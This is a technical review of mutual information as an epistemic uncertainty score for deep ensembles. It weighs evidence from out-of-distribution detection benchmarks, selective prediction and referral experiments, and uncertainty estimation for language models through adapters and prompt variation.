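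For a deep network, it is hard to estimate how much posterior weight each parameter setting should get. The training loss measures how well a setting fits the data, but the weight should also reflect how many similar settings surround it, and in millions of dimensions their volume can matter more than the fit. A network that fits the data well but disagrees with the others is therefore strong evidence that the data leave the answer open, but it doesn't establish how high the score should be, because that also depends on the network's posterior weight.

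## Whether the score detects unfamiliar inputs

Many researchers expect mutual information to detect unfamiliar inputs because training makes every network in an ensemble fit the same examples. The networks should therefore agree on inputs similar to those examples. Training does not make them agree elsewhere, so their predictions should differ more as inputs move away from the training data. An exact posterior behaves this way only under a suitable prior over functions. Researchers usually demonstrate the effect on toy problems with a few input variables, and tests on photographs have been less favourable.

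### A test with 200 classes of photographs

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 of ImageNet's classes. They tested the ensemble on nine unfamiliar datasets. One contained ImageNet classes that resemble the 200 but do not overlap with them. Others were less similar to the training data, such as close-ups of textures, frames from colonoscopy videos and randomly generated noise.

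They compared mutual information with several rivals, including energy, a score computed from the logits v_k of one network:

energy = −ln Σ exp(v_k)

Higher energy indicates a less familiar input. Unlike entropy, energy changes when every logit increases by the same amount. Logits of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12 and 10, so their entropies are identical, but their energies are −2.1 and −12.1. Mutual information is also computed from probabilities, so it cannot use this difference.

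The table gives averages over the nine datasets. The false-positive rate is the error rate on one group of images, familiar or unfamiliar, when the threshold classifies 95% of the other group correctly.

| Score | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| Entropy of a single network | 86.0% | 62.1% |
| Average entropy | 88.1% | 57.5% |
| Total entropy | 88.2% | 58.0% |
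| Energy of a single network | 88.6% | 47.7% |
| Energy averaged over the ensemble | 90.2% | 43.4% |

Mutual information from five networks detected unfamiliar inputs less well than the entropy of one network. The gap was especially large on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, where the false-positive rate was 90% for mutual information and 59% for the single network's entropy. Every score did poorly on the classes that resemble the training classes, with an AUROC of 77.9% for mutual information, 77.6% for averaged energy and 79.8% for average entropy.

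The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information did best. The dataset consists of images that a trained ResNet classified confidently even though they belong to none of its classes. Selecting images this way puts any score based on a single network's confidence at a disadvantage. Xia and Bouganis suggest that it also makes each network in the ensemble more confident on these images, which allows the networks to disagree more.

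### Why unsure networks get low scores

Total entropy cannot exceed ln K nats when there are K classes. Since the score is the total entropy minus the average entropy,

score ≤ ln K − average entropy

If every network's prediction has close to the maximum entropy, the score must be low, however much the networks differ. Suppose there are 200 classes and, for an unfamiliar image, each of five networks spreads its probability evenly over its own random choice of 100 classes. The average entropy is 4.61 nats, out of a maximum of 5.30, so the score cannot exceed 0.69. Its expected value is 0.58. Now suppose the image is of a familiar dog, and three networks assign a probability of 1 to husky while the other two assign a probability of 1 to malamute. The average entropy is zero and the score is 0.67. Mutual information therefore ranks the dog as less familiar than the unfamiliar image, while average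 entropy ranks them correctly.

The strict ceiling matters only when the networks' predictions are very uncertain. With five networks, the score cannot exceed 1.61 nats anyway, so with 200 classes the ceiling is the tighter limit only when the average entropy is above 3.69 nats. But lower confidence reduces the score well before the average entropy gets that high. If two networks predict opposite classes with log-odds of 3 and −3, the score is 0.50 nats. With log-odds of 1 and −1, they still predict opposite classes, but the score is 0.11 nats.

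The ceiling explains only part of what Xia and Bouganis observed. They compared familiar and unfamiliar images that had the same average entropy, and therefore the same ceiling. On most of the datasets they plotted, the two groups still had very similar scores, though the texture images scored slightly higher. So the networks disagreed about as much on a familiar but ambiguous photograph as on an unfamiliar one. This contradicts the original expectation more directly than the low AUROC does.

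Ensembles nevertheless detected unfamiliar images better than single networks. Xia and Bouganis attribute this to averaging the networks' entropy or energy scores, which cancels some errors because different networks make different ones. This explanation doesn't use disagreement between networks as a signal. Their formal argument, from Jensen's inequality, guarantees an improvement only in the detector's logarithmic loss, but averaging also raised the AUROC, from 86.0% to 88.1% for entropy and from 88.6% to 90.2% for energy.

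### Blurred images and new classes

Later experiments show that the result depends on what makes an input unfamiliar. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (Kotelevskii, Kondratyev and colleagues, 2024) used ensembles of 20 networks and distinguished unusual inputs that still have a correct label, such as a blurred photograph of a frog, from photographs of classes the networks never saw, for which none of the available labels is correct.

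The next table gives some of the AUROC values, which appear to pool several loss functions. Under logarithmic loss, the uncertainty of individual networks is their average entropy, and the disagreement among them is mutual information.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Uncertainty of individual networks | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blurred CIFAR-10 | 83.3% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.1% | 90.2% |
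| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 94.6% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Blurred CIFAR-100 | 70.2% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 85.0% | 75.1% |

Disagreement did better on blurred images from familiar classes and worse on images from new classes. Results were mixed for images that were both blurred and from new classes.

Schweighofer and colleagues found much the same in their 2024 comparison, which used ensembles of ten networks. A measure of total or aleatoric uncertainty detected the unfamiliar images best in 15 of the 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets they tested. The exception was the pair with small ImageNet pictures as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one. When they instead damaged CIFAR-10 test images with noise, blur and other corruptions at five levels of severity, measures of disagreement did best at intermediate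 levels, and all types of measure did about equally well at the highest.

### A poor posterior, a poor measure or the wrong task

These failures could mean that ensembles approximate the posterior badly. Five networks give a noisy estimate of disagreement, which harms mutual information more than average entropy. But the ensembles of 20 also detected new classes less well when disagreement was the score, so noise from small samples is unlikely to be the only cause. Samples from a near-exact posterior might disagree more on unfamiliar photographs, but nobody has computed one for a network of the size that Xia and Bouganis used.

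The method used to approximate the posterior affects how well mutual information detects unfamiliar inputs. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, computed mutual information with both dropout and a Laplace approximation, each applied only near the last layer of the network. The Laplace approximation gave the higher AUROC on all ten pairs of datasets. For example, with the same pretrained ImageNet classifier and ImageNet-O as the unfamiliar images, AUROC was 78.9% with the Laplace approximation and 71.1% with dropout.

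The ceiling is a reason to fault the measure itself, because it follows from the definition and applies even with an exact posterior. If every plausible parameter setting gives an uncertain prediction for an unfamiliar image, even the exact score is low. But replacing mutual information with another measure of disagreement has not solved the problem. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, Kotelevskii and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 74.1% with pairwise disagreement and 72.8% with the reverse form, both below the 75.1% in the table.

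They think the problem lies in the task. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs has to divide its probability between the two even when shown a pigeon. No true probability of "cat" exists for a pigeon, so the posterior cannot represent uncertainty about it. If every parameter setting gives even odds, mutual information is zero. This is correct under the model's assumptions, because labelling the pigeon "cat" or "dog" would teach the modeller nothing about the parameters. But the user wanted to know whether the image showed either animal, and the model has no way to express that it shows neither.

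This explanation fits the evidence best, because the same ensembles and measures succeeded on blurred images and failed on new classes. It does not fully excuse the failure, since people commonly use mutual information to detect new classes. *probly* (Hofman, Damke et al., 2026) describes detection of unfamiliar inputs as the task researchers most often use to judge epistemic estimates. The explanation gives a second reason, besides D'Angelo and Henning's, to doubt that test, because if new classes fall outside what the model can be uncertain about, a low AUROC does not prove that the epistemic estimate is bad.

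### Whether the two estimates are separate

Using mutual information alone to detect unfamiliar inputs makes sense only if it carries information that average entropy lacks. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared the two scores on ImageNet for twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions, including deep ensembles, dropout and a Laplace approximation. The rank correlation between the scores across test images ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, depending on the method. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve methods.

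Some correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates is justified. Ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so networks should be uncertain about them both because they are ambiguous and because there is less data on them. To estimate how much of the correlation this explains, Mucsányi and colleagues used datasets in which several people had labelled each image, and treated the spread of the labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty. Its rank correlation with the networks' epistemic estimates was at most 0.45. They conclude that the rest of the correlation comes from the way the formulas divide the uncertainty. This figure may be too low, however, because many images have the same spread of labels, and such ties prevent even a perfect estimate from reaching a correlation of 1.

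Mutual information and average entropy can be highly correlated even though the ceiling forces mutual information down when average entropy is very high. This can happen if most familiar images have low or moderate average entropy, a range in which both quantities can rise together. Consistent with this, Schweighofer and colleagues found that their measures were strongly correlated on CIFAR-10 test images but only weakly correlated on photographs of unfamiliar scenes.

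De Jong, Sabatelli and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Uncertainty Disentanglement Error in Classification*, object that a correlation across images cannot show whether a method is at fault, since the two kinds of uncertainty may simply occur together. They prefer to change one kind and see whether the estimate of the other stays put. In one experiment they vary the amount of training data, which should affect only epistemic uncertainty. In another they shuffle a growing share of the labels, which should affect mainly aleatoric uncertainty. They combine the results into a disentanglement error:

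error = |r(ale, size)| + |1 − r(epi, size)| + |1 − r(ale, noise)| + |r(epi, noise)|

Each r is the correlation, across training runs, between accuracy and the negative of the average uncertainty. For example, r(epi, size) comes from the epistemic estimate in the experiment that varies the size of the training set. A perfect separation has an error of zero. (The values they report appear to be this sum divided by four.)

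They tested four approximate posteriors on two image datasets, a table of wine measurements and a set of brain recordings. Deep ensembles with the usual entropy formulas had the lowest average error, 0.41. Flipout, a layer with random weights, had an average error of 0.44, a difference within the margin of error. The main alternative to the entropy formulas, in which the network predicts a variance for each logit, had average errors between 0.51 and 0.73. By this standard, mutual information is better than the alternative, though both are imperfect.

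One result from De Jong and colleagues also complicates the finding by Wimmer and colleagues that average entropy falls sharply as training data grow. Networks underfit when they see few examples for the usual number of passes, which raises the average entropy, so De Jong and colleagues trained longer on smaller datasets. On CIFAR-10, the average entropy then rose with more data. The separation still failed, because the average entropy should have stayed constant, but the direction of the failure depended on the length of training.

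In a third experiment, de Jong and colleagues left one CIFAR-10 class out of training and then tried to detect its images, repeating this for every class. They expected average entropy to perform at chance (50%) because the networks had learned nothing about the noise in the missing class.

| Approximate posterior | Mutual information | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 64.9% | 65.1% |
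| Random removal of weights | 65.8% | 65.7% |
| Flipout | 57.9% | 62.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 70.1% | 68.9% |

Average entropy detected unfamiliar images about as well as mutual information. De Jong and colleagues suspect that the networks map familiar and unfamiliar images to the same internal features, and they left this experiment out of the disentanglement error. Their expectation of a difference was also questionable, because a network trained to recognise trucks and horses may well be unsure about an image that has the features of neither. Average entropy can therefore rise even when the two kinds of uncertainty are correctly separated. The disentanglement error compares averages over whole datasets, so a low value does not establish that mutual information ranks individual inputs well.

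### Choosing a score for the task

If no score measures only one kind of uncertainty, it may be better to choose each score for the decision it has to support. Mucsányi and colleagues argue for this with a test on ImageNet photographs, which they corrupted enough to reduce accuracy by 27%. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes, detected the corrupted images best. Among methods that sample predictions, an ensemble of several output layers on one shared network did best, but only with a well-chosen score. With the estimates from the entropy formulas, it did no better than an ordinary network.

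This result limits what the CIFAR-10 corruption experiments can support, because disagreement had no advantage here on mildly damaged inputs from familiar classes. Mucsányi and colleagues had trained the Mahalanobis method to recognise corruptions of exactly the severity they tested, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level. A detector tuned to one kind of unfamiliar input may therefore be a poor choice for someone who doesn't know which kinds will occur.

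The Mahalanobis score was nevertheless almost unrelated to disagreement among human labellers, as a purely epistemic score should be. Its rank correlation with the uncertainty of an ordinary network was only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore propose using a separate estimator for each kind of uncertainty instead of splitting one entropy into two parts.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, also argue that no single measure is best, but they recommend mutual information for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Like Alamri and colleagues, they derive measures, including mutual information and variance, from loss functions. They add a measure of disagreement about the most probable class, based on zero-one loss, which counts wrong answers. Their theory shows which loss to choose when a model can abstain, but they base their recommendation for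 unfamiliar inputs on experiments.

The next table shows some of the AUROC values from their work on proper scoring rules. Food101 contains photographs of dishes, and Places365 contains photographs of scenes.

| Familiar → unfamiliar | Approximate posterior | Mutual information | Variance | Zero-one measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | Ensemble of 5 | 86.0% | 85.2% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | Ensemble of 5 | 87.2% | 86.8% | 77.6% |
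| ImageNet → ImageNet-O | Laplace | 78.9% | 71.3% | 67.8% |
| ImageNet → house numbers | Dropout | 96.9% | 58.0% | 85.7% |
| Food101 → Places365 | Dropout | 98.7% | 80.3% | 91.7% |

Mutual information came first in every comparison they made, including those not shown here. This does not contradict Xia and Bouganis, because all three columns measure disagreement. They did not compare these measures with average or total entropy, which beat mutual information in most of the other studies.

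The small-spread formula suggests why variance does so much worse with many classes. Suppose a prediction is spread evenly over m classes, and each probability varies between networks with a standard deviation of a tenth of its mean. Mutual information is about 0.005 nats for any m, because the formula divides each variance by the class's mean probability. The sum of the variances is 0.01/m, which falls from 0.005 with two classes to 0.0001 with a hundred. If unfamiliar images spread the predictions over many classes, variance can give them low scores even when the networks differ as much in relative terms as they do on other images.

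### Evidence from 2026

*Not Just How Much, But Where* ran the test on hospital records instead of photographs, with intensive-care patients as the familiar cases and newborns as the unfamiliar ones. An ensemble of five networks reached an AUROC of 75.2% with mutual information, 75.0% with variance, and 70.1% with the probability of the most likely class. These results come from a single ensemble, so the 0.2-point difference between mutual information and variance means little, but mutual information's lead of about five points over the top probability is larger than most of the differences on CIFAR-10.

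The same experiment shows why average scores can mislead. The newborns' average variance was 2.7 times that of the intensive-care patients, and their average mutual information was 2.3 times as high, yet variance had the slightly lower AUROC. A few very high scores can raise a group's average without improving the ranking of the rest. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), which proposes a new kind of ensemble for large pretrained models, also compares averages. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, its ensemble gave the unfamiliar images 3.4 times the average mutual information of the familiar ones, compared with 3.2 times for an ordinary deep ensemble. The paper takes this to mean that disagreement is concentrated where it is informative. The higher ratio is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that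 the new ensemble detects unfamiliar images better.

The *probly* benchmark from November 2026 also used ImageNet, with all 1,000 classes. Hofman, Damke and colleagues gave each method its own epistemic score and tested it on nature photographs and textures, two of the sources Xia and Bouganis had used. Deep ensembles clearly outperformed a single network, while evidential networks were among the worst. Because the benchmark compares methods rather than different scores from one ensemble, it is stronger evidence for using ensembles than for using mutual information. Anyone who has trained an ensemble can compute average entropy and averaged energy from the same forward passes as mutual information, so comparing all three scores on a sample of plausible unfamiliar inputs takes almost no extra work.

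## Whether the score tells a model when to abstain

Most users care whether an input is unfamiliar only because the model may get it wrong, and models make mistakes on familiar inputs too. Selective prediction deals with mistakes directly by letting the model abstain when its score is high. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers. Risk is its average loss on those inputs, for example the share of wrong answers. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is good, lowers risk. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives a curve, and a smaller area under it means the score ranks the inputs better by loss.

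### The order that minimises risk

Hofman and colleagues derive the best possible order. Suppose a model sorts n inputs from the lowest uncertainty score to the highest, and let c_j be the expected loss on the input in position j. The model first answers only input 1, then inputs 1 and 2, and so on until it answers all n. Its average risk over these levels of coverage is

(1/n) Σ w_j c_j, where w_j = 1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n

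Inputs near the front have larger weights because the model answers them at more levels of coverage. With three inputs, the weights are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. The sum is smallest when the inputs are ordered from lowest to highest expected loss, so the ideal score is the expected loss or any score that ranks inputs in the same order.

The model doesn't know the true class probabilities, but it can average the loss over its posterior. If it predicts with the averaged probabilities p̄_k and pays logarithmic loss, its expected loss is

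E[−Σ p_k ln p̄_k] = −Σ p̄_k ln p̄_k = H(p̄)

which is the total entropy. If the loss simply counts wrong answers, the model names its most probable class and expects to be wrong with probability 1 − max p̄_k. Mutual information leaves out the errors that the model expects from chance, but those errors still count as wrong answers.

Suppose two networks each give a 50% probability to both possible classes of an image. The mutual information score is zero and the expected error is 50%. For a second image, one network gives the first class a probability of 90% and the other gives it 60%. The score is about 0.09 bits and the expected error is 25%. A model that abstains by mutual information rejects the second image first, although it is half as likely to get that image wrong as the first one.

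If a test set contains equal numbers of each image and the averaged probabilities are correct, the model is wrong 37.5% of the time when it answers everything. Abstaining on the half with the higher mutual information raises the error rate on the rest to 50%, while abstaining on the half with the higher total entropy lowers it to 25%.

Hofman and colleagues point out that with two classes, total entropy and one minus the top probability always rank predictions in the same order. With more classes, the rankings can differ. A prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit and an expected error of 50%. A prediction that gives one class 60% and eight others 5% each has an entropy of 2.2 bits but an expected error of 40%. A model that abstains based on total entropy would reject the second prediction first, which makes sense if the goal is to reduce logarithmic loss but not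 if it is to reduce the number of wrong answers.

### Tests on tables of data and retinal scans

Hofman and colleagues tested the theory with random forests, treating the decision trees as samples from a posterior. One forest predicted the type of tree cover on a piece of land, and the other identified poker hands. The table gives the area under the risk curve, averaged over three runs, where lower values are better.

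| Score used to abstain | Tree cover: errors | Poker: errors | Tree cover: log loss | Poker: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus top probability | 0.204 | 0.156 | 0.942 | 0.764 |
| Total entropy | 0.234 | 0.171 | 0.916 | 0.736 |
| Average entropy | 0.243 | 0.233 | 0.938 | 0.925 |
| Mutual information | 0.276 | 0.224 | 1.047 | 0.884 |

For each loss, the score that the theory recommends did best of these four. Using mutual information instead of the top probability increased the area for errors by 35% on tree cover and 44% on poker. Poker should have been the more favourable test for mutual information, because the cards fully determine the hand and so none of the errors come from chance. On poker, mutual information did slightly better than average entropy, by less than the variation between runs, but clearly worse than either score of total uncertainty.

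These forests are not neural networks, and mutual information can predict errors better in other settings. In Fellaji and colleagues' experiments, it detected the errors of ordinary deep ensembles far better than random guessing would. When the image nearly determines the label, little of the error comes from randomness in the labels, so it matters less that mutual information leaves this randomness out.

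Even the recommended score depends on the quality of the probabilities. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise sight-threatening damage in retinal scans and refer uncertain cases to a doctor. They chose total entropy as the score because both chance and lack of knowledge can cause a wrong diagnosis. They trained on 35,126 scans from the United States and tested on other scans from the same source and on 2,929 scans from India, taken with different equipment. The next table shows performance on the scans the model kept after referring 0%, 50% or 70% of the total. AUROC here measures how well the predicted probabilities separate damaged eyes from the rest.

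| Method | AUROC, US scans | AUROC, Indian scans | Accuracy, Indian scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87.4% → 91.1% → 94.9% | 92.2% → 80.1% → 55.4% | 86.2% → 87.6% → 85.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4% → 95.3% → 97.4% | 94.0% → 87.4% → 65.3% | 86.8% → 88.1% → 88.2% |
| Deep ensemble of 3 | 90.3% → 91.7% → 95.0% | 94.2% → 91.2% → 67.4% | 87.5% → 92.4% → 90.1% |
| Mean-field inference | 83.3% → 85.5% → 88.2% | 91.4% → 93.8% → 93.0% | 84.1% → 92.1% → 92.7% |

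Referral helped on the US scans. On the Indian scans, referring 70% of cases lowered AUROC for ten of the twelve methods in the benchmark, and Band and colleagues judge that most methods' uncertainty estimates there were no better than random referral. Accuracy at the same referral rate fell only for the single network. The two measures can diverge when a model is confidently wrong about a minority of the scans it keeps. If it keeps 90 healthy eyes and 10 damaged ones, classifies them all as healthy, and gives the damaged ones the lowest probabilities of damage, its accuracy is 90% and its AUROC is zero.

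The task has two classes, so ranking cases by top probability would have given the same order as ranking them by total entropy. The failure therefore came from the probabilities, not from a mismatch between the score and the loss. Mean-field inference had one of the lowest AUROC values on US scans but was among the few methods for which referral helped on Indian scans, so the approximate posterior that worked best for familiar patients did not work best for new ones. Band and colleagues used only total entropy as a score, so their results don't show whether mutual information would have been a better way to choose which cases to refer.

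Referral worked well when the shift was in severity instead of country. Networks trained only on scans with moderate damage or less then had to classify severe cases, and Monte Carlo dropout reached 100% accuracy after referring about half of them. The single network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to reach the same accuracy. Unlike a single network, dropout can express disagreement, but so can several variational methods that did worse than the single network.

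### When leaving out chance is an advantage

The case for total entropy assumes that the model correctly estimates how random the outcome is. Bickford Smith and colleagues show in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that total uncertainty is the model's best estimate of its own expected loss under squared error, but that this estimate isn't guaranteed to be accurate. On shifted data, the average entropy can be badly wrong, and a score that leaves it out, such as mutual information, may then rank inputs better.

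Suppose two networks both give a familiar but ambiguous scan a 70% probability of damage, and the true error rate on such scans is 30%. For a scan from a new camera, they give 95% and 60%, but they have learned little about such scans and are wrong half the time. Total entropy is 0.88 bits for the familiar scan and 0.77 for the new one, so it incorrectly ranks the familiar scan as riskier. Mutual information is zero for the familiar scan and 0.14 bits for the new one, so it ranks them correctly, but only because the networks disagree about the new scan.

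Linander and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in one of their three architectures. They measured accuracy for each combination of total entropy and mutual information, pooling clean images with images that had up to 27% of their pixels turned black or white. For the fully connected ensemble on CIFAR-10, accuracy followed total entropy closely. For the convolutional ensemble, it depended on both quantities about equally. For the transformers, accuracy rose as mutual information fell, but among images with the same mutual information, accuracy was no higher when total entropy was lower.

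They then used 10,000 labelled images to build a 16 × 16 table of expected accuracy for each combination of the two quantities. Choosing training images with the table worked better than using either quantity alone, though the table also had the benefit of those extra labels. The same table could rank inputs for abstention without anyone having to decide in advance which kind of uncertainty matters. It would need enough labelled examples from the conditions in which the model will work, and the patterns differed between architectures and datasets.

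The right score also depends on what happens after the model abstains. If a doctor will always supply the correct diagnosis, referral avoids the model's entire expected loss, so the decision to refer should be based on total uncertainty. If a wrong answer incurs a loss of 1 and a referral incurs a loss of c, the model should refer whenever one minus its top probability exceeds c.

Some experts know the true probabilities but cannot foresee the outcome, such as a meteorologist who takes over a forecast from a weak model. The expected logarithmic loss of such an expert is the average entropy, so referral reduces the expected loss by exactly the mutual information. Referring a fair coin toss does not reduce it at all, even though the model's expected error rate is one half.

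An expert who knows which network is right would reduce the expected error rate by E[max p_k] − max p̄_k, the zero-one measure of disagreement that Hofman and colleagues use. Suppose there are two classes, and two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to the same class. The expert would name that class whichever network is right, so the expected error stays at 25%. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the expert's answer would depend on which network is right, and the expected error falls from 45% to 15%. A system that can request more labels faces a similar choice, since labels help only where the uncertainty is reducible.

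### Thresholds after a model changes

A deployed system usually has a fixed threshold, so it refers more or fewer cases if scores rise or fall overall. Suppose mutual information scores follow an exponential distribution and a hospital sets the threshold so that the model refers 10% of cases. The threshold is then 2.3 times the average score. Now suppose the hospital moves to a wider network and every score halves. The average falls in score that Kirsch found were at least this large. With the same threshold, the model refers only 1% of cases.

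Computing the score more accurately can also change how many cases a fixed threshold refers. Replacing an ensemble of five networks with one of fifty removes most of the small-sample bias and raises the average score by about 22%. In the same example, referrals rise from 10% to about 15%, although the patients are the same and the networks have learned nothing new about them. A test that reports only AUROC could miss both changes.

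Thresholds on expected error can fail after retraining too. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed, 2026) compared two networks on photographs of clothing, using Monte Carlo dropout. The more accurate network was markedly overconfident, and its probabilities were less well calibrated than the other network's. Switching to it would reduce mistakes overall but could let more of them past a threshold set for the less accurate network.

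Mistakes in a model's expected error are easier to detect than mistakes in its mutual information score. If a model assigns an expected error of 20% to a set of cases, it should be wrong on about 20% of them, which anyone with labelled data can check. No similar check exists for a mutual information score of 0.1 bits, because no single outcome reveals what the score should have been.

One solution is to set a referral rate instead of a score threshold. Band and colleagues recommend reading the rate off a curve of performance against referrals, either to reach a target such as 95% accuracy or to stay within the number of cases that doctors can review. The level of the score no longer matters, but the curve must come from data similar to those the model will be used on. A clinic that relied on the US curve for dropout would expect an AUROC of 97.4% after referring 70% of patients, but would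 get 65.3% on the Indian scans.

### What varies in a language model

Computing mutual information for a language model requires several versions of the model, but most systems run only one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that treating this single trained model as the whole posterior makes the score zero for every question. All the uncertainty then counts as chance, even when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that language models also have far too many parameters for an ordinary posterior approximation, and that users often have no access to those parameters.

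Researchers therefore usually vary only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves an original weight matrix W unchanged and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 8, an approximate posterior over the adapter covers 65,536 parameters, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W.

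*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compares several ways of doing this, including adapter ensembles and a Laplace approximation. Its own method randomly switches an adapter's rank components on and off, using ten random patterns per prediction. *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (2026) constructs a curve through the space of adapter weights and computes the mutual information between the prediction and the position on the curve.

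| Method | What it samples | What it leaves fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter ensemble | Separately trained adapters | The base model |
| Laplace approximation | A Gaussian around one adapter | The base model and the choice of peak |
| Random rank patterns | Which rank components are active | The base model and the trained components |
| Curve of adapters | The position on the curve | The base model and the curve |
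| Alternative prompts | The wording or interpretation of the question | All the weights |

The weight-based methods in the table measure uncertainty about how to adapt the base model and treat the base model's knowledge as fixed. If the base model never learned a fact and gives two answers 50% each, and fine-tuning does not change those probabilities, every adapter will give the same 50%. The mutual information is then zero, even though one training example might settle the question. In *BaLoRA* (2026), which splits uncertainty by variance instead of entropy, the epistemic part explicitly covers only the adapted parameters, and the aleatoric part reflects the base model's predictive uncertainty.

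The main reason for these restrictions is to save memory and training time. In one comparison in *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), an ensemble needed about three times the memory and training time of one ordinary adapter, while a single adapter with a distribution over its weights needed 1.003 times the memory and 1.23 times the training time. These figures don't measure how close the resulting scores are to those of a posterior over the whole model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that small models disagreed much less when they shared most of their training and differed only in such add-ons, which suggests that the scores will be too low.

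### From tokens to answers

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) treats K adapters as posterior samples and computes the usual entropy difference at every token. It scores the whole text by averaging the highest 7% of the token scores. *TokUR* (2025) also works token by token, but gets its samples by adding random low-rank perturbations to the weights.

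Adding up token scores doesn't give the mutual information of the whole answer. An answer from one of five adapters can contain at most ln 5 = 1.61 nats of information about which adapter generated it, but an average of 0.02 nats over 200 tokens adds up to 4 nats. The sum can exceed the limit because the early tokens make some adapters more plausible than others, while the token formula still weights them equally.

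Token scores also depend on wording. If one adapter begins its answer with "Paris" and another with "The capital is Paris", they can disagree completely about the first token while giving the same answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by grouping answers with the same meaning and computing entropies over the groups, which turns question answering into a classification problem.

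Methods that vary the prompt use the same subtraction, but the result can have the opposite meaning. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?" If the question could refer to two sports and the model is certain of the winner in each, its answers differ completely between the two interpretations. The mutual information between answer and interpretation is 1 bit, but it reflects an unclear question rather than missing knowledge, so the system should ask which sport the user means.

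The separation is imperfect because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may also give different answers to different versions of the prompt. *From Answers to Interpretations* therefore recommends measuring ambiguity from the interpretations, before the model answers any of them. This also saves computation when the system would ask for clarification instead of answering.

### Predicting wrong answers

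Tomov and colleagues asked when mutual information from an ensemble of language models indicates a real error. They measured the error as the KL divergence of the averaged prediction p̄ from the true distribution of answers. If a question has only one correct answer y*, this equals −ln p̄(y*).

In that case, high mutual information guarantees a substantial error, because total entropy is at least as large as mutual information. With two possible answers and a score of 0.5 nats, neither answer can have a probability above about 0.80, so the error is at least 0.22 nats. Low mutual information doesn't guarantee a small error, because all the models may assign high probability to the same wrong answer. It makes a small error likely only if the individual models are accurate on average. Their entropies are then close to zero, so mutual information is almost the same as total entropy, and the proof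 therefore supports using it mainly where it adds little to that simpler score.

When a question has several correct answers, a model can have high entropy without needing to abstain. One of their questions asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, and heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. They estimate true probabilities of 35%, 36% and 29% from how often the question and each answer occur together in text. A model that matches these probabilities has a total entropy of 1.1 nats, almost the maximum for three answers. This spread comes from chance and doesn't cause errors, so a user would want the score to leave it out. Mutual information does so, since it is zero if every network in an ensemble gives these probabilities.

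But if three networks are each certain of a different component, the mutual information is also 1.1 nats, the highest possible value, even though the averaged prediction is almost exactly right. Tomov and colleagues prove that when several answers can be correct, the error can be zero at any mutual information score. The proof doesn't establish how often such cases occur, but in their experiments on ambiguous questions, existing methods performed close to chance.

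Their measure of error is stricter than most users need for abstention, because it compares the model's probability for every answer with the true probability. In the fire-triangle example, each of the three overconfident networks would still give the user a correct answer. The result is therefore strong evidence against treating mutual information as the distance from the true distribution, but weaker evidence about how often a user would receive a wrong answer.

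*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding information about whether a question is ambiguous improved uncertainty-based predictors of wrong answers for every model, dataset and uncertainty measure it tested. The measures were based on the meaning of the answers, and the predictors needed training questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear. The result suggests that a given level of uncertainty should count as a much stronger warning on a clear question than on an ambiguous one.

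No such adjustment helps when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that most current methods measure how consistent a model's answers are, not whether they are correct. Adapters on one base model are especially prone to this problem because they can all inherit the same error. Their mutual information is then close to zero. If the base model is confident, the total entropy is also close to zero, and neither score would make the system abstain. Catching such errors requires an outside source, such as a reliable document or a person who knows the answer.
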